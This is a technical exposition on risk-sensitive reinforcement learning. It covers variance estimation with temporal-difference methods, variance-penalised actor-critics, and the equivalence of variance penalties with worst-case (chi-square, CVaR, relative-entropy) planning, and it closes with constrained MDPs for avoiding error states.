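An agent can account for later risk by passing squared errors back through the states, as it does with rewards. Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018) derived a Bellman equation for this in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*. In the published version, *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods*, they recognise Sato and colleagues' 2001 algorithm as the simplest case of their own.

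Let R be the return from state s and R′ the return from the next state s′. The difference between the return and its expected value is

R − v(s) = δ + γ(R′ − v(s′)).

Squaring both sides gives δ², γ²(R′ − v(s′))² and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because R′ − v(s′) averages to zero from every next state. The variance from s is therefore

V(s) = E[δ² + γ²V(s′)].

This has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation, with δ² as the reward and γ² as the discount factor, so any method that learns values can also learn the variance.

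In the fishing-boat example, γ is 0.5 and the squared error of a trip north averages 0.75 × 0.125² + 0.25 × 0.375² = 0.047. The sale adds no error and the boat returns to the harbour after two steps, so the variance V from the harbour is 0.047 + 0.25² × V. This gives V = 0.05, the same value as before. In the corridor example, the squared error of 25 at the coin toss passes back to the choice of corridor, where the agent can still act on it.

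This method is also less noisy than learning the second moment. In the earlier chain of two states, where the variance is 10 from A and 8 from B, a step from A gives an ordinary error of 1 or −1, so δ² is always 1. The error in the variance estimate is 1 + 10 − 10 = 1 if the agent stays in A and 1 + 8 − 10 = −1 if it moves to B. The second-moment method gave errors of 13 and −13. If the variance estimates are stored in a table and start at zero or above, they also cannot become negative.

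Sherstan and colleagues compared the two methods on a chain of four states with random rewards. With equal step sizes for values and variances, the methods performed about equally well. When the values were learned faster than the second moment, the second-moment method's variance estimates first fell well below zero, while the direct estimates rose smoothly to the correct level.

In another test, the researchers deliberately added errors to the values. The second-moment estimates were closer to the truth on average but much noisier, and the direct method had the lower total squared error. They expect the difference to be greatest when returns are large, as in one well-known version of the helicopter task, where the penalty for a crash is one million, or one trillion when squared.

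### Two critics for simulated robots

Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, used the direct method to improve policies. One critic learns the ordinary value Q of each action, and a second learns the variance σ of the return that follows it. The policy shifts towards actions with a high Q − ψσ. Three step sizes make the value critic learn fastest, the variance critic more slowly, and the policy slowest.

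They added the variance critic to PPO and tested it on three simulated robots.

| Task | Mean return, PPO | Mean return, two critics | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,557 | 1,373 | −93% |
| Hopper | 1,944 | 1,624 | −39% |
| Walker2d | 3,058 | 2,625 | −24% |

The mean return fell by 12% to 16%, so the abstract's claim that the method performs "on par" does not hold for the robots. Jain and colleagues also rebuilt Tamar and Mannor's second-moment method on PPO. This version's mean return stayed within 3% of PPO's, but its variance was substantially lower only on HalfCheetah, where it fell by 50%.

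Zhang and colleagues had found that older methods for penalising the variance of the whole return learned very little on such robots. The two methods built on PPO did learn, which suggests that the older methods did poorly partly because of their training algorithms.

The policy update has a flaw that these tests would not expose. In the earlier example, a fair coin sends an agent either to a state that pays 4 or to a state where it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 3 or 5. If it gambles with probability x, the variance of the whole return is 4 + 0.5x − 4x². At x = 0.5, this variance falls at a rate of 3.5 as x increases. The formula in the 2021 paper instead gives a rise at a rate of 0.5, because it counts only the variance that remains after the choice.

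With ψ above 4, the agent would therefore learn to take the certain 0. This lowers the mean from 4 to 2 and raises the variance from 0.5 to 4, so both get worse. The proof omits a term for the policy's effect on the errors of earlier steps, so its guarantee of a locally optimal policy does not hold in general. The flaw matters less in grids where noisy squares have the same average reward as the others. In those grids, the method learned to avoid the noisy squares, with lower variance and a similar mean.

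An off-policy version learned to avoid a noisy puddle from the recorded steps of an agent that moved at random. It weights each step by how much more or less likely the cautious policy is than the random one to take the same action. Its value critic therefore learns the ordinary values of the cautious policy, as Sarsa does, rather than the optimal values.

### One critic with the penalty built in

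Jain and colleagues wrote that a single update for both value and variance was impossible, because the penalty changes with the policy and its values. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (September 2026) nevertheless folds the penalty into one critic, by treating it as fixed during each update. In the version based on Q-learning, the critic learns towards

r + γ max over a′ of (Q(s′, a′) − βσ̂(s′, a′)),

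where σ̂ is an estimate of spread with an upper limit and β is its weight. One variant calculates σ̂ from how far the value estimate has moved around its running average during training. The other keeps ten additional tables, each of which learns from a random half of the steps, and uses the variance among them. This resembles the disagreement among the driving agent's ten heads.

Neither quantity is the variance of the return. Suppose the agent discovers a guaranteed reward, so a value jumps from 0 to 50 after the first 100 of 10,000 updates. Nothing in the task is random, but the first variant's estimate is still about 800 at the end, before the limit applies. The convergence proof requires only that the penalty stay within its limit, so it does not guarantee a lower variance.

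Even with an exact variance, the critic would penalise the same gamble more the further away it was, because it subtracts the variance again at every step. In the corridor example without discounting, entering the first corridor would have a value of 5 − 50β if the coin toss were two steps away and 5 − 100β if it were four steps away. Nobody can recover the ordinary values from this critic, since a value of 4 may mean a guaranteed return of 4 or a mean return of 5 with 1 deducted for variance.

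In a grid with a noisy puddle, the first variant lowered the variance of the return from about 3,000 to 500 with little change in the mean. Both variants matched or beat the two-critic method there. The first needs hardly any extra computation, while the second needs about ten times as much per update as an ordinary agent.

The paper also tests the variants on a simulated production line for superconducting tape, where the agent adjusts a heater's current and voltage. A model fitted to 58,240 factory measurements predicts the tape's quality, measured by how much current it can carry. The simulation adds random noise, which grows when the heater is near its limits or its settings change abruptly.

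With β = 0.01, the first variant lowered the standard deviation of the return by 63%, from 6.78 to 2.52, and the average current the tape could carry by 6%. With β = 0.1, the second variant also reached 2.52, but this was a reduction of only 44% because its comparison agent had a standard deviation of 4.48. Both comparison agents use β = 0, which removes the penalty, so they should behave alike, and much of the apparent difference between the variants is probably due to chance. At β = 0.01, the second variant's returns varied more than those of its comparison agent.

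### Which methods keep ordinary values

| Method | What it learns or calculates | Ordinary value function |
|---|---|---|
| Gehring and Precup, with Sarsa | Values and controllability | Yes, for the cautious policy |
| The same rule with Q-learning | Values and controllability | Yes, the optimal one, if the agent uses a table and keeps trying every action |
| Griesbach and D'Eramo | Values and the size of their errors | Yes, for the reward-seeking policy |
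| Policy gradient with a variance penalty and no critic | Mean and variance of the whole run | No |
| Second-moment critic | Values and second moments | Yes, for the current policy |
| Sherstan and colleagues | Values and variances | Yes, for the policy under study |
| Safe option-critic | Values, with a penalty on the policy | Yes, for the current policy |
| Variance-penalised actor-critic of 2021 | Values and variances | Yes, for the cautious policy |
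| *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* | Values with penalties deducted | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Values of the adjusted reward | No, unless the designer adds a second critic |
| Robust dynamic programming | Worst-case values | Not directly, but a planner can calculate it from the nominal model |

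## How variance penalties and worst-case planning are related

Variance penalties guard against unlucky outcomes, while worst-case planning deals with errors in the model. The two can give the same score to a single decision, but their scores diverge over many steps. The reasons for this also explain much of the difference in how hard they are to compute.

### The penalty inside a worst case

Suppose outcome i pays xᵢ and has a nominal probability pᵢ. An opponent may replace these probabilities with others, qᵢ, as long as the chi-square distance between the two stays within a limit ρ:

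Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ ≤ ρ

Let uᵢ be the relative change in each probability, so that qᵢ = pᵢ(1 + uᵢ). These changes must average to zero, because the new probabilities still add up to 1, and the limit means that their squares average at most ρ. The mean payment J changes by the average of uᵢ(xᵢ − J). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this average is at most √(ρV), where V is the variance. The opponent reaches that bound by changing each probability in proportion to the outcome's distance from the mean, with uᵢ = −(xᵢ − J)√(ρ/V). Therefore

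worst-case mean = J − √(ρV).

A fair coin that pays 0 or 10 has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. With ρ = 0.04, the formula gives 5 − √0.04 × 5 = 4, which is the mean when the probability of winning 10 falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The chi-square distance between the two distributions is 0.1²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 0.04, which equals the limit ρ.

*Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) derives the formula this way for a sample of n observations. Its limit is proportional to 1/n, so the penalty is proportional to 1/√n, like an ordinary margin of error.

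Other distances give nearly the same result when the limit is small. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves this for a broad family of distances, and *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that the worst model still shifts each probability roughly in proportion to the outcome's distance from the mean. A relative-entropy limit of 0.05 corresponds to ρ = 0.1. In the earlier example with next states worth 10, 5 and 0, the variance is 12.25, so the formula gives 4.5 − √(0.1 × 12.25) = 3.39. The exact worst case was 3.41 for both directions of relative entropy. A total-change set behaves differently because its penalty depends on the gap between the best and worst outcomes instead of the variance.

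The formula penalises the standard deviation. To get a penalty of λ times the variance instead, the planner removes the opponent's limit and adds 1/(4λ) to the mean for each unit of chi-square distance. With λ = 0.04, this is 6.25 per unit. The opponent lowers the coin's winning probability to 0.3, which reduces the mean to 3 and adds 6.25 × 0.16 = 1. The total is 4, the same as 5 − 0.04 × 25.

Variance penalties and worst-case planning match only if the opponent can tamper with every chance event, including those whose probabilities the planner knows. In the earlier choice among three options, the planner knew that option A's coin was fair, so A's variance did not affect its worst-case mean.

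### Where the formula fails

The opponent cannot reduce a probability below zero, so the formula is exact only if no outcome exceeds J + √(V/ρ). The coin meets this condition up to ρ = 1, where the opponent makes losing certain. At ρ = 4 the formula gives −5, although the coin never pays less than 0.

The formula fails much sooner when prizes are rare. A free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.01 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9.95. With ρ = 0.04, the formula gives it a value of −0.99. The true worst case is 0, because the opponent can at most remove the prize.

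*Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an exact version for any ρ. The planner caps all the values at some level, applies the formula to the capped values, and chooses the cap that gives the highest result. For the ticket, the best cap is 0, which gives the correct value of 0.

A free ticket gets a negative price because the penalty itself is flawed. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) points out that a penalty on the variance or the standard deviation is not monotone, so one return can score lower than another despite being at least as good in every outcome. This can happen however small the penalty's weight, because a sufficiently rare prize raises the weighted standard deviation by more than it raises the mean.

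With the variance penalty, the formula fails for outcomes above J + 1/(2λ), the same cut-off above which an agent refuses reward after good luck. The cut-offs match because the opponent multiplies the probability of a return R by 1 − 2λ(R − J), which also determines how much a small increase in R changes the score. Above the cut-off this factor is negative, so the variance penalty in effect gives the outcome a negative probability.

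In 2009, Maccheroni and colleagues repaired the criterion by requiring the opponent's probabilities to be zero or above. In the first section, an option that paid 4 or 26 on a fair coin scored 2.9 with λ = 0.1, less than a certain 4. Under the repaired criterion, the opponent sets the probability of 26 to zero, which adds a penalty of 2.5 to the score, giving 4 + 2.5 = 6.5.

Raising a payment never lowers the repaired score, but it may leave the score unchanged. In this example, every upper payment above 14 gives the same score, so a chance of receiving 1,000 is worth no more than the same chance of receiving 26. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) identifies this indifference as the repair's remaining weakness.

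### Coherent risk measures

A risk measure turns a random return into a single score. Grand-Clément calls one coherent if it meets four conditions:

- A return that is at least as good in every outcome never scores lower.
- Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds that amount to the score.
- Doubling every payment doubles the score, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- A blend of two returns scores at least as much as the same blend of their scores, so diversifying never hurts.

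When there are finitely many outcomes, every coherent risk measure is the worst-case mean over some set of probability distributions. Conversely, every such worst-case mean is a coherent risk measure, since it meets all four conditions for coherence. Someone who chooses a coherent risk measure therefore also chooses an uncertainty set, even if the nominal probabilities are known to be right.

The best-known example after the mean is the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) describes it as the worst-case mean when an opponent can multiply any outcome's probability by at most 1/α. Suppose a return is 0, 5 or 10 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and α is 0.4. The worst 40% of outcomes consist of all the 0s and a fifth of the 5s, and their average is 1.25. An opponent who can multiply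 probabilities by up to 2.5 raises the chance of a 0 to 0.75 and gives the remaining 0.25 to the 5, which also produces a mean of 1.25.

Conditional value at risk over the worst 40% of outcomes does not depend on the other 60%, so several policies can share the best conditional value at risk while having different means. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives an algorithm that picks the one of these policies with the highest mean.

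### Exponential utility and relative entropy

An older way to express caution is to maximise the average of an exponential utility, −exp(−R/β), where R is the return and a smaller β means more caution. Converted back into units of reward, the score is

−β log E[exp(−R/β)] = min over q of (E_q[R] + βD(q‖p)),

where E_q is the mean under the opponent's distribution q, and D(q‖p) is its relative entropy from the nominal distribution p. The opponent again pays a price for changing the model instead of facing a limit. The expression on the left is also the formula that combined the scores of several reward models.

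For the fair coin with β = 10, the score is 3.80. The opponent lowers the winning probability to 0.27, which gives a mean of 2.69, and the penalty for this change adds 1.11 to the score. The variance penalty with the corresponding weight, 1/(2β) = 0.05, gives almost the same score, 3.75. But exponential utility always rises with the return, so an agent that uses it never refuses a free reward. Exponential utility is not coherent, however, because it fails the scaling condition.

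Osogami's *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012) extended this equivalence to decisions over many steps. An agent that optimises exponential utility behaves as if it faced an opponent who can change the transition probabilities at every step, with a penalty proportional to the relative entropy of each change. The published formula multiplies this penalty by the risk-aversion parameter, 1/β in this notation, but it should use the reciprocal, β, as Grand-Clément's version does.

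### Chance averages out over many steps

For longer runs, the equivalence depends on whether the opponent's limit applies to each step or to the whole run. The total from 100 separate tosses of the coin that pays 0 or 10 has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 50. A single toss for 0 or 1,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 500.

| Score | 100 tosses for 10 | One toss for 1,000 |
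|---|---|---|
| Worst-case mean, ρ = 0.04 at every toss | 400 | 400 |
| Mean minus 0.2 × standard deviation | 490 | 400 |
| Mean minus 0.04 × variance | 400 | −9,500 |

The worst-case mean is the same for both, because a rectangular opponent can lower the winning probability to 0.4 at every toss. These changes compound, so over 100 tosses the chi-square distance between the opponent's distribution of whole runs and the nominal one is 1.04¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 49.5, compared with a limit of 0.04 for one toss. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of tosses, because good and bad luck partly cancel.

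The variance penalty matches the worst case for the separate tosses only because their variances add up. The penalty is a hundred times as large for the single toss, where the whole outcome depends on one event.

The right deduction for the separate tosses depends on what the planner is unsure about. If the coin is fair, a shortfall of 100 would be very bad luck. If the coin is biased towards losing, the same error recurs at every toss, and a mean of 400 is a real possibility. Rigter remarks that worst-case planning suits policies used many times, because the fluctuations between runs then average out but the model's error remains.

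A planner who has a belief about the possible models can account for both chance and ignorance of the true model in one calculation. Suppose a coin's winning probability is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal likelihood. For one toss the variance is 25, of which chance contributes 24 and ignorance of the bias 1. For 100 tosses of the same coin, chance contributes 2,400 and ignorance 10,000. Rigter proposes a method of this kind that optimises the conditional value at risk over both chance and the agent's belief about the model, and updates that belief as the agent gains experience.

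### One budget for the whole run

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) shows that the conditional value at risk, at level α, of the whole run's cost equals the highest expected cost that a certain kind of opponent can cause. At each step the opponent multiplies the probabilities of the next states by factors it chooses, but the product of these factors along any run may not exceed 1/α. A large factor at one step therefore leaves less room for large factors at other steps, so "the worst cannot happen at each time".

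In an example with two tosses of a fair coin, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0. The worse half of all runs consists of every run with two tails and half of the runs with one head, so the conditional value at risk at α = 0.5 is 0.5. The opponent has a budget of 2. It raises the probability of tails on the first toss from 0.5 to 0.75, a factor of 1.5. If the coin lands tails, a factor of 2/1.5 remains, enough to raise the probability of a second tail to 0.67. If it lands heads, a factor of 4 remains because the opponent has halved the probability of that outcome, and this is more than enough to make tails certain on the second toss. The expected total is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.33 = 0.5, which equals the conditional value at risk.

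A rectangular opponent could up to double a probability again at each toss, so it could make tails certain both times and reduce the expected total to 0. Osogami proved that planning against such an opponent is the same as applying the conditional value at risk at each step, working backwards from the last.

Under repeated application, the score depends on when the agent learns the result as well as on how the return is distributed. The two tosses score 0, but a single draw that gave totals of 0, 1 and 2 with the same probabilities would score 0.5.

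Applying a risk measure repeatedly keeps plans consistent over time. Osogami's *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) gives an example of a preference that seems reasonable but that no discounted expected utility can represent. A simple modification of discounted expected utility represents the preference but leads to decisions that conflict over time, a problem that iterated risk measures avoid.

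A variance penalty on the total return, by contrast, scores a policy using only the distribution of its return, but the resulting plans are inconsistent over time. An agent that replans after good luck will take the reward it had planned to refuse.

Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, exponential utility is the only family of measures that depends solely on the distribution of the return and allows consistent step-by-step planning. Its extreme cases, the mean and the worst possible outcome, are the only coherent measures that meet both conditions.

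### What this implies for computation

When there is only one decision to make, optimising for the worst case can be easier than optimising the penalised objective it resembles. Duchi and Namkoong study how to fit a model to data while penalising the standard deviation of its losses. The penalised objective may not be convex even when the losses are, so a method that improves the fit step by step can get stuck in a local optimum. The worst-case objective is convex whenever the losses are, so standard methods can find its global optimum.

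Over many steps, planning takes little computation if the opponent's budget resets at each step, because robust dynamic programming then needs to track only the current state. If one budget covers the whole run, the opponent's remaining options depend on what has already happened, and the uncertainty set links different states and times. Grand-Clément expects such problems to be difficult in general. The mean-variance criterion is hard for a similar reason, because the value of the next reward depends on the rewards already received.

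Exponential utility avoids this difficulty. The utility of the total reward is the product of a factor for past rewards and a factor for future ones, so past rewards do not affect which action is best. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that the planner can solve a modified Bellman equation without adding the accumulated reward to the state.

Some shared budgets are also manageable. In a model called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", the transition probabilities can depart from their estimates at most K times in a run. The planner adds the number of departures so far to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most K + 1, so 1,000 states become at most 4,000 when K is 3. But as Grand-Clément points out, the agent must be able to observe the transition probabilities that applied at each step, and most agents see only the resulting states.

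### Steady returns and hidden dangers

A policy with low variance can still be unsafe. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) shows this with a tank that feeds a distillation column. The column works best with an outflow of 0.8, and the agent loses reward in proportion to the squared difference from that figure. The inflow is random, and the tank's level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75.

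An agent that always sets the outflow to 0.8 gets the highest possible return with no variance, regardless of the level, so no variance penalty would discourage this policy. With average inflow, the level would peak at 0.74, and a slightly wetter run would break the upper limit. The inflow distribution that Geibel and Wysotzki use implies that the policy breaks one of the limits in more than 40% of runs. They also tried a learning method with adjustable risk aversion, and it learned the same policy at every setting.

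Worst-case planning would also choose this policy. The reward depends only on the outflow, so the return is the same under every inflow model, however large the uncertainty set.

Robust policies also have no guarantee if the true probabilities are outside the uncertainty set. In the fishing-boat example, always sailing north guarantees an expected return of at least 0.27 if the probability of finding fish there is at least 0.4. If the true probability is 0.2, the expected return is 0.13.

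Chi-square limits, conditional value at risk and exponential utility, like relative-entropy sets, offer no protection against a disaster that the model leaves out, because the adversary in each case cannot give a positive probability to an outcome whose nominal probability is zero.

### Constraints on what the reward omits

Geibel and Wysotzki instead measure risk separately from return, as the probability of ever entering an error state, such as a tank level outside its limits. They look for the policy with the highest return among those whose risk stays below a chosen threshold. This is a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises one expected total while keeping another within a limit.

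A designer could instead subtract a large penalty from the reward for each error. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the probability of an error under the resulting policy is unknown, and that it seems wrong to trade a chemical plant's yield against an explosion that could kill people.

The agent learns a value function for risk alongside the ordinary one for reward. It receives a signal of 1 when it enters an error state and 0 otherwise, so the expected total of these signals is the probability of an error. It chooses actions by multiplying the expected reward by a weight and subtracting the risk. The weight starts at zero and rises until the risk reaches the threshold. Because the two functions are separate, the ordinary values of the current policy remain available.

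With a 10% limit on the risk, the agent's total squared deviation from the ideal outflow averaged 0.020, compared with 0.048 for an earlier optimisation method. Much of the advantage came from reacting to the tank's level. A version that fixed all its actions in advance had a deviation of 0.062.

The limit on risk adds little computation when the planner knows the model. If both totals use the same discount factor and the agent may randomise, it adds one linear constraint to an ordinary linear program. For a fixed starting state, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state.

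A constraint covers only the harms somebody has listed, and the agent estimates their probability from a model or simulator that may be wrong. For example, a fishing company could limit how often its boats trawl over fragile seabed, but it would first need to know where the seabed is fragile.
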